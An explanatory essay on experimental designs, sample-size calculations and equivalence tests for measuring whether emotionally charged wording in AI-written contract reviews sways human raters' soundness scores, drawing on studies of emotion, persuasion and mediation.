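In *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tried to change how much people use their feelings rather than how much they feel. In four experiments with 3,884 people in total, they told some participants to judge headlines using emotion rather than reason, and others to use reason rather than emotion. Three of the experiments also had a control group that received neither instruction. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

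Belief in false headlines averaged 1.20 points above the bottom of the scale in the control group and 1.32 in the emotion group, a relative increase of 10%. Belief in true headlines didn't change significantly. Instructing participants to rely on reason made no significant difference compared with the control group.

The manipulation check helps explain that last result. On a five-point scale, people in the control group already rated their use of reason at 3.90, and the instruction raised it only to 4.14. A company that asks its raters to rely on reasons may see a similarly small change, because most of them think they already do. If the effect of urgency stays at 4 points, the gap stays at 6.8, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that urgency doesn't matter.

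The emotion instruction may therefore make a better test, even though no company would want its raters to follow it in ordinary work. It raised the reported use of emotion from 2.50 to 3.47. If it made urgency count for more in raters' scores, the gap would grow. But it also lowered the reported use of reason to 2.91, so a wider gap could come from careless reading. Martel and colleagues argue that relying on emotion is what increases belief in false headlines, because the reason instruction didn't reduce that belief. But the reason instruction barely changed how much people said they reasoned, which weakens the argument.

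Martel and colleagues acknowledge that such a blunt instruction may lead people to give the answers they think the experimenter wants. In the fourth experiment, which recruited 1,175 people from a different online platform, the instructions had no effect, possibly because fewer people followed them. The experiments also tested only whether relying on emotion in general changes belief. They didn't compare charged and plain versions of the same headlines, so they don't show whether a headline's own wording has that effect.

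### Setting the feeling or nudging it

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, work out how much a researcher can learn from experiments like these. In their *parallel design*, she splits raters at random between two experiments. In one she randomizes only the version. In the other she randomizes the version and also sets each rater's urgency at a level chosen at random. Readers of both versions then feel equally hurried on average, so only the direct effect remains:

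indirect effect = gap when urgency varies freely − average gap when the researcher sets urgency

For the contract, that is 6.8 − 2 = 4.8. The formula avoids sequential ignorability but needs two other assumptions.

*Consistency* means that a rater who feels a given amount of urgency gives the same verdict whether the text or the researcher caused the feeling. Without it, the researcher can't learn anything about the mechanism from the second experiment. *No interaction* means that, for every individual rater, a given change in urgency affects the verdict equally in both versions. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which this holds on average but for no individual, and the formula gives zero when the true indirect effect is 1, the largest possible. The researcher can compare the gap in verdicts between the two versions at different levels of urgency, but this only tests whether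 the assumption holds on average.

*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) uses a related design with three groups. Researchers set the intermediate variable in one group, measure it in another, and do neither in the third. With this design, no rater would have to report her urgency and give a verdict in the same session. The design still needs a form of consistency.

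A researcher can't set a rater's urgency at exactly 6, so Imai and colleagues propose an *encouragement design*, in which the researcher randomly nudges the feeling up, nudges it down or leaves it alone. The design assumes that the nudge affects the verdict only through the feeling, and that it never moves anyone's feeling in the opposite direction to the one intended. The results apply mainly to *compliers*, the people whose feelings respond to the nudge. Delays and reappraisal can serve as nudges, but a notice about the wording can't, because it is meant to change how raters act on their urgency, not how much of it they feel.

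Imai and colleagues use the immigration experiment by Brader and colleagues to show how both assumptions could fail. A researcher could make people anxious by having them write about a frightening memory. But participants might take the task as a hint that the study is about the dangers of immigration, and some might feel calmer after writing.

To compare the designs, Imai and colleagues simulated a population that matched the immigration data. The table shows the range of possible indirect effects on opposition to immigration for each design if the researcher allows for interaction. Even an unlimited number of participants wouldn't narrow these ranges.

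| Design | Possible indirect effect, in percentage points | True value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Only the news story randomized | −17.5 to 82.5 | 30.1 |
| Parallel | 9.0 to 69.3 | 30.1 |
| Encouragement, everyone | 2.6 to 71.8 | 30.1 |
| Encouragement, compliers only | 8.9 to 68.6 | 39.2 |

For the threatening story about a Latino immigrant, intervening on the feeling showed that the effect was positive, which the ordinary experiment could not do. The size of the effect remained very uncertain. For the comparison story, where the true effect was close to zero, none of the designs could show whether it was positive or negative.

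### Estimating first and intervening second

*Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* (Blanco, Matute and Vadillo, 2012) is a useful model because it estimates mediation in one study and intervenes in the next. Depressive realism is the finding that people with more symptoms of depression are sometimes better at noticing when they have no control over events. Blanco and colleagues suspected that this happens because they do less. Someone who rarely presses a button sees fewer coincidences between pressing it and getting what she wants.

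In the first study, 49 students tried to make flashes appear on a screen by pressing the space bar, which had no effect. Students with more depressive symptoms pressed less often and tended to report less control (a standardized slope of −0.27, just short of significance). When the analysis controlled for how often they pressed, the slope for symptoms shrank to −0.06. This result would be expected if pressing mediated the link between symptoms and reported control, but, as is usual in mediation analyses, nobody had randomized the mediator.

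In the second study, Blanco and colleagues told some of 198 internet users to press often and others to press on half the trials. Fixing the rate of pressing should remove depression's effect on beliefs about control if depression affected those beliefs by making people press less, but not if it affected pressing and beliefs separately. Symptoms no longer predicted how often people pressed or what they believed about their control (a slope of 0.01 for beliefs). A sample this large would probably have shown an association as strong as the one in the first study.

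However, everyone in the second study received one of the two instructions. No group pressed as it liked, so we cannot be sure that these people would have shown depressive realism without instructions. The contract study avoids this problem by including raters who get no intervention.

The randomized comparison also gave weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. People told to press often did so on 65% of trials, compared with 48% in the other group, but they rated their control only 4.5 points higher on a 100-point scale, with a standard error of about 4.4. Most of the evidence that pressing creates a feeling of control came from comparing people who chose to press different amounts. People can also control their key presses far more easily than their feelings, so a researcher who repeats these two steps with urgency as the mediator should expect a smaller change in it.

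### The cost of testing a change in the gap

The change in the gap combines four averages, each with its own random error, so the earlier formula needs a 4 in place of the 2:

raters per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ change in gap)²

Detecting a notice's reduction of the gap from 6.8 to 4.4 requires 4 × 7.84 × (20 ÷ 2.4)², or about 2,178 raters in each of four cells. That is 8,712 people, compared with 272 to detect the gap itself. With only 136 raters per cell, the 95% confidence interval for the change would extend 6.7 points on either side of the estimate, too wide to distinguish a notice that removed the whole indirect effect from one that did nothing.

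A stronger intervention saves the most money. If it removed all 4.8 points of the indirect effect, 545 raters per cell would be enough. The researcher should therefore pilot several notices or instructions before choosing one, though the strongest is likely to have the most side effects.

She can save more by having each rater score several different outputs, half of them charged and half plain, which again cancels out differences in strictness. The study then needs only two groups, one with the notice and one without:

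raters per group = 4 × 7.84 × (standard deviation ÷ change in gap)² × (1 − *h*) ÷ *m*

Here *m* is the number of outputs each rater scores in each version, and *h* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between raters. If *h* is 0.4 and each rater scores ten charged and ten plain outputs, the study needs 2,178 × 0.6 ÷ 10, or about 131 raters per group.

This is optimistic because it assumes that the wording sways every rater equally. If raters' true gaps vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, she needs about 199 raters per group. More outputs per rater would lower that number, but never below about 68, because a small group might by chance contain unusually suggestible people.

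Repeated ratings also let feelings carry over from one output to the next, and raters may forget an instruction as they go. Bago and colleagues repeated their instruction after every fourth headline, and in their last study they printed it above each one. A notice is easy to repeat, but a ten-minute delay before each of 20 outputs would keep each rater waiting for more than three hours, so a researcher testing delays will need shorter ones or many more raters.

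## Planning a study and reading its results

A company that suspects dramatic wording of swaying its raters should first find out whether the wording changes their scores at all. Tests of what raters feel are much more expensive and can wait for the answer. For AI-written contract reviews, a plan could run like this:

1. Draw 40 reviews at random from those the AI wrote in dramatic language, and write a plain version of each. Show each of the 80 texts to one reader who takes no further part, and ask how urgent the matter feels.
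2. If the charged versions clearly feel more urgent, recruit 320 raters and randomly assign four to each text. Each rater scores one text for soundness and hears nothing about feelings until she has done so.
3. If the scores differ between versions, find out whether urgency is responsible. Some new raters report their urgency before scoring, and others get an intervention such as a delay.

The pilot has 40 readers per version, more than enough to detect an average rise of 1.2 points in urgency. Because each text has only one reader, the pilot can't validate any single pair, so an editor still has to check each plain version against its inventory of claims. The pilot also shows whether the texts raise the intended feeling. In the pilot for their fallacy study, Chen and colleagues found that language models made arguments more emotional 94% of the time, but in 74% of cases people saw a different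 emotion from the intended one. Chen and Eger used software to classify each rewrite as emotional or calm. When the result didn't match the intended tone, GPT-4o tried again, up to five times.

The 320 raters serve as the unasked group, and they can still answer a question about urgency after scoring.

Before she sees any scores, the researcher should register her choices, including the main outcome (the average difference in soundness scores), the rules for excluding careless raters and faulty pairs, and the result she would need to move on to the next stage. Otherwise, she could try many comparisons and find an effect by chance. Five feelings and three outcomes allow 15 comparisons, and if these were independent and each tested at the 5% level, she would have a 54% chance of at least one false positive.

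She also needs a stopping rule. If she checks the results after every 64 raters and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%. The simplest rule is to recruit all 320 raters and analyze the scores once. If she also wants to check the results halfway through, she can use a significance threshold of 2.9% both times, which keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%.

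Continuing only after a significant result has two drawbacks. The first is that significant estimates tend to be too large. If the true gap were 3 points, studies of this size that found a significant rise would report about 6 on average. The last stage therefore needs its own group of raters who get no intervention, to measure the gap again. The second is that opposite effects, such as urgency raising scores and lost credibility lowering them, could cancel out and end the study. Stopping there may be acceptable to a company that only wants to know whether its current scores are distorted. It would be a mistake if the company were about to teach its raters to ignore urgency, because the loss of credibility would still lower scores.

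### Forty outputs instead of one

Dramatic wording probably affects some outputs more than others. Suppose its effect averages 6.8 points across the AI's contract reviews, with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher who tests one review might happen to pick one where the effect is 2 points, or 12. The error from her choice of outputs is:

standard error from outputs = 5 ÷ √(number of outputs)

The number of raters doesn't appear in this formula. With more raters, she could measure the effect more precisely for the outputs she chose, but she wouldn't learn about the effect for other outputs.

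| Pairs of texts | Standard error from outputs alone | Total standard error with 160 raters per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.48 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 2.74 |
| 40 | 0.79 | 2.37 |

All three designs use 320 raters, so the extra outputs cost only the editor's time.

Ignoring this error leads to false positives. Suppose dramatic wording raised the scores of some reviews and lowered those of others, with an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 5. A researcher who tested one pair with 160 raters per version, and used the ordinary formula for the difference between two groups, would find a significant effect 42% of the time. With 1,600 raters per version, this would rise to 78%. Her finding would be correct for that one review but not for the AI's reviews in general. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) notes that this error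 rate can approach 100% as the number of participants grows.

A standard deviation of 5 is an assumption, but research on persuasion suggests it is reasonable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to use a strong or weak threat. For each choice they calculated a *prediction interval*, the range that should contain 95% of the effects in future studies. For 28 of the 30, this range included both positive and negative effects. More intense language made almost no difference on average (its correlation with persuasion was 0.018), but its prediction interval ran from −0.195 to 0.230, or roughly −8 to +9 points on the contract example's scale. Strong threats helped a little more on average, and their effects varied even more widely. These studies measured attitudes, intentions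 and behavior instead of ratings of soundness, and their participants differed as well as their texts, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

For the experiment in *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) wrote 336 arguments, one for each combination of 14 rhetorical techniques, 12 British policy issues and two sides. People saw two at a time and picked the more persuasive. Appeals to authority did well on average, while personal attacks and metaphors did badly. But persuasiveness varied much more among arguments that used the same technique than it did between the techniques' averages, and some appeals to authority were among the weakest arguments of all. A study that tested only one appeal to authority could therefore have been badly wrong about the technique.

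### Outputs and raters as samples

A statistical model can allow for variation between outputs by including *random effects*. These treat the outputs in the study as a sample from a larger set, and estimate how much the members of that set vary. For the contract reviews:

score = average + gap × version + output + output's own deviation × version + rater + error

Version is +½ for the charged text and −½ for the plain one. The output term accounts for some reviews scoring higher than others in both versions. The deviation is how far one review's gap is from the average gap, and its standard deviation is the 5 points assumed above. The rater term accounts for some raters being stricter than others, which the model can separate from other error only if each rater scores several texts.

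If each rater gives only one score, the researcher can do nearly the same thing more easily by subtracting each review's average plain score from its average charged score and treating the 40 differences as her data. Their standard deviation would be about 15, and 15 ÷ √40 gives the 2.37 in the table.

When raters score many texts, as they may in the last stage, the model should also include a term for each rater's gap, because some people are more suggestible than others. It may also need a term for personal taste. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (Judd, Westfall and Kenny, 2017) cites a study in which 31 people judged the attractiveness of 60 faces. Differences between judges accounted for 15% of the variation, and particular judges' liking for particular faces accounted for 33%.

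Judd and colleagues also show that a small set of items limits statistical power, however many raters take part. With ten contract reviews, a researcher can't have an 80% chance of detecting an average gap smaller than about 5 points, even with unlimited raters. With 40 reviews, that limit falls to about 2.3 points. Judd and colleagues suggest giving different items to different groups of raters. If 30 raters have time for 15 texts each, three groups of ten can each rate a different 15, so the study covers 45 texts.

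Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that experiments often need only five to ten well-chosen texts, not dozens, because it matters more whether the texts have an effect for the reason the researcher thinks. Simonsohn recommends plotting the effect for each text instead of reporting only the average. In one example, an experiment with 20 pairs of stories found that people think it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if it was intentional, but only 11 of the pairs showed a significant effect on their own. The largest effect came from a pair in which a man cut himself either on purpose or while chopping vegetables, and readers may have wanted to get him help rather than punish him.

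The disagreement is partly about aims. A company wants an estimate for the reviews its AI writes, so it needs a random sample of them, while a psychologist testing a theory may learn more from a few carefully prepared pairs. Plotting each review's difference is a good idea for both, since a pair that lost a caveat in rewriting might stand out. But with four raters per text, each difference has a standard error of 14 points, so the plot would show mostly noise. Reducing that error to 3 points for just ten reviews would take about 1,780 raters. The researcher could do this as a follow-up if the average gap turned out to be large.

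### Patterns of results

| Result | Likely reading | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The charged version raises urgency, but scores stay the same | Raters feel hurried without letting it affect their scores | Whether the interval for the gap is narrow, and whether raters miss more mistakes |
| Scores change, but urgency doesn't | The wording works by another route, such as apparent confidence | Whether it raised a feeling that nobody asked about |
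| Both change, but intervening on urgency leaves the gap as it was | Urgency accompanies the effect without causing it | Whether the intervention worked, and how large a change the study could have missed |
| Both change, and the intervention shrinks the gap | Urgency causes at least part of the effect | Whether the intervention also changed trust, memory or attention |
| The plain version lost substance | The gap mixes wording with content | How many pairs have the fault |

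The third result is the easiest to misread. A change in the gap of "0 points, give or take 5" allows for a drop of 5 points, so even if a delay did lower urgency, urgency could still be causing most of a 6.8-point gap.

Scores that stay the same as urgency rises don't rule out an effect on raters, who may still be missing more mistakes, as people did in the fallacy experiment.

If a plain version has lost substance, the researcher can't use that pair to support any of the other readings. If it's her only pair, she has to rewrite the text and start again. In a study with 40 pairs, a missing caveat that changed one review's gap by 10 points would move the average by only a quarter of a point. She can also leave out faulty pairs if someone who hasn't seen the scores decides which ones are faulty.

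### What a null result can exclude

If the 320 raters produce a nonsignificant gap of 1 point, it would be wrong to report that the wording had no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of them relying on a nonsignificant result. A study can show that an effect is too small to matter, but not that it is exactly zero.

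To do that, the researcher sets an *equivalence bound*, the smallest gap she would care about. She then runs two one-sided tests, one against the possibility that the true gap is at or above the bound and one against the possibility that it is equally far below zero. In practice she can check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds, which Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, explain is the same test in another form. (The interval is 90% instead of 95% because each one-sided test uses 5%.)

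The bound should be the smallest difference that matters in practice. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of people with back pain marking its intensity on a 100-millimeter line. The smallest important difference there is 9 millimeters, because that is where patients begin to say they feel slightly better. A company could choose the smallest gap that would change which model it releases. Suppose it settles on 3 points. At that gap, a randomly chosen reader of the charged version would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of the other version 54% of the time, instead of 50%.

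With a standard error of 2.37, the 90% interval around an estimate of 1 point runs from −2.9 to 4.9. That rules out the 6.8 points in the contract example, but not a gap of 3 or 4. Even an estimate of exactly zero would have an interval from −3.9 to 3.9, so this study could never show that the effect is within 3 points. For an 80% chance of showing it when the true average is zero, the standard error must be no more than:

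3 ÷ (1.645 + 1.28) = 1.03

If the wording affected every review equally, 762 raters per version would achieve this. If its effect varies across reviews with a standard deviation of 5, the number of raters needed depends on how many reviews she uses.

| Reviews | Raters needed per version |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 40 | About 1,880 |
| 100 | About 1,000 |

So showing that dramatic wording is harmless takes far more work than detecting a 6.8-point gap. A company that hopes to show this should plan for the extra work from the start.

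The bound is also useful when the result is significant. If the 320 raters produced a gap of 6.8, its 95% interval would run from about 2.2 to 11.4. The researcher could say that the wording raises scores, but not that it raises them by more than 3 points. Isager and Fitzgerald recommend a *three-sided test*, which checks whether an effect is below the bounds, between them or above them. Here it would rule out an effect below the bounds, but would not show whether the effect is between or above them.

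Some outputs can sway raters even when the average effect is close to zero. Simonsohn reanalyzed an experiment in which students chose partners for a task from photographs. An expansive, powerful pose made a significant difference for about half of the people in the photographs, and it lowered the share of students who chose one man from 47% to 13%. The original report had concluded that the pose made no difference to how often students chose Black partners, because the averages were 23% and 22%. Similarly, if the effect of dramatic wording on the ratings of contract reviews averaged zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, it would still raise or lower about a third of the ratings by more than 5 points.

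### Whether the influence is a fault

A confirmed gap shows that raters score the same advice differently depending on how the AI words it. Whether that is a fault depends partly on whether a feeling can be good evidence.

Chen and colleagues argue that an appeal to emotion is not always a fallacy, although researchers who build software to detect fallacies often count it as one. People can have good reasons for an emotion, such as fear in a burning house. By the same reasoning, a client who feels nothing when she reads that an offer is about to close may not have grasped the deadline, and vivid wording might help her give it the weight it deserves.

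Blumenau and Lauderdale describe a similar dispute among political theorists. An older view holds that rhetoric harms democracy by putting passion ahead of reason. Others, including Simone Chambers, defend rhetoric that informs people and makes them think, and object mainly to appeals unrelated to a proposal's merits. On that view, a dramatic sentence about a closing date is acceptable if the date is real but not if it is invented.

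The feeling arguably shouldn't count, because the soundness of the advice depends on the contract, the price and the date, which don't change with the wording. The closing date may justify some urgency, but the plain version gives the date too. The extra 1.2 points come from the phrasing, which an AI can add to bad advice as easily as to good.

For a question about soundness, this second argument is more convincing, but the plain version's score may still be wrong. Suppose the plain version averages 60 and the charged version 66.8, and experienced contract lawyers with plenty of time would give the advice 67. Then the raters of the plain version undervalued the advice, perhaps because they skimmed over the date, and the drama happened to push scores toward the right answer. The gap is still a sign of unreliable judgment, but removing the drama would make the scores less accurate.

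The company can resolve much of the dispute by deciding what to ask raters. If it asks "How sound is this recommendation?", the extra urgency a rater feels shouldn't affect her answer. If it asks "How well does this answer get the client to act in time?", that urgency is relevant, because the answer may need to create it. If it asks "Which answer is better?", each rater has to decide whether her feelings count, and the company has little reason to object if she takes them into account.

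Comfort works the same way. When a user whose dog has died asks for a few kind words, a rater who finds the reply consoling has some evidence that it is good, though the evidence is limited because the rater isn't the one grieving. If the user asks whether a lump on the dog's neck needs a vet, an equally warm reply might distract the rater from its wrong advice to wait. When accuracy and comfort both matter, the company can ask for a separate score for each and decide openly how much weight to give them.

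### Sound and flawed advice in both wordings

Whether emotional wording helps or harms judgment also depends on how it affects ratings of bad advice. To test this, the researcher can write a flawed counterpart of each review, in which the assistant overlooks a clause that makes the client liable for the seller's debts and still recommends signing. She then has four texts: a sound review and a flawed one, each in a charged and a plain version.

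Suppose the sound advice averages 60 in plain wording and 66.8 in charged wording, and the flawed advice averages 40 in plain wording. The table shows three possible scores for the flawed advice in charged wording.

| Flawed advice, charged wording | Sound minus flawed, plain wording | Sound minus flawed, charged wording |
|---|---|---|
| 46.8 | 20 | 20 |
| 52.8 | 20 | 14 |
| 38.8 | 20 | 28 |

If the score is 46.8, the drama raises the ratings of good and bad advice equally. Raters can still tell them apart, but they favor dramatic answers over equally good plain ones, and a model trained on their ratings will probably become more dramatic. A score of 52.8 is worse, because the drama raises the ratings of bad advice more and hides some of its faults. If the score is 38.8, the drama makes raters better at telling good advice from bad, perhaps because alarm makes them read the contract more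 closely. That hardly seems a fault in their judgment, even though sound, plain answers still get lower ratings than equally sound dramatic ones.

In the fallacy experiment, people labeled fewer arguments as fallacious when the wording was emotional. They may have become worse at spotting flaws, or just more lenient toward arguments of every kind. The experiment couldn't show which, because every argument in it was flawed, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. If it had included sound arguments, leniency would have made people accept more of those as well.

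The crossed design needs more raters than a simple comparison of wordings. Detecting a fall from 20 points to 14 takes about 350 raters for each of the four kinds of text, and more if the effect varies between reviews. The flaws should also vary, since urgency might keep raters from noticing a missing clause but not an arithmetic mistake.

To test whether the feeling is fitting, the researcher can similarly change the danger instead of the advice. In half the reviews the closing date is final, and in the other half the seller will extend it on request. Both wordings include this information. If raters treat urgency as evidence of a real danger, the dramatic wording should raise scores mainly when the date is final. A rise of 6.8 points in both cases would mean they were responding to the tone.
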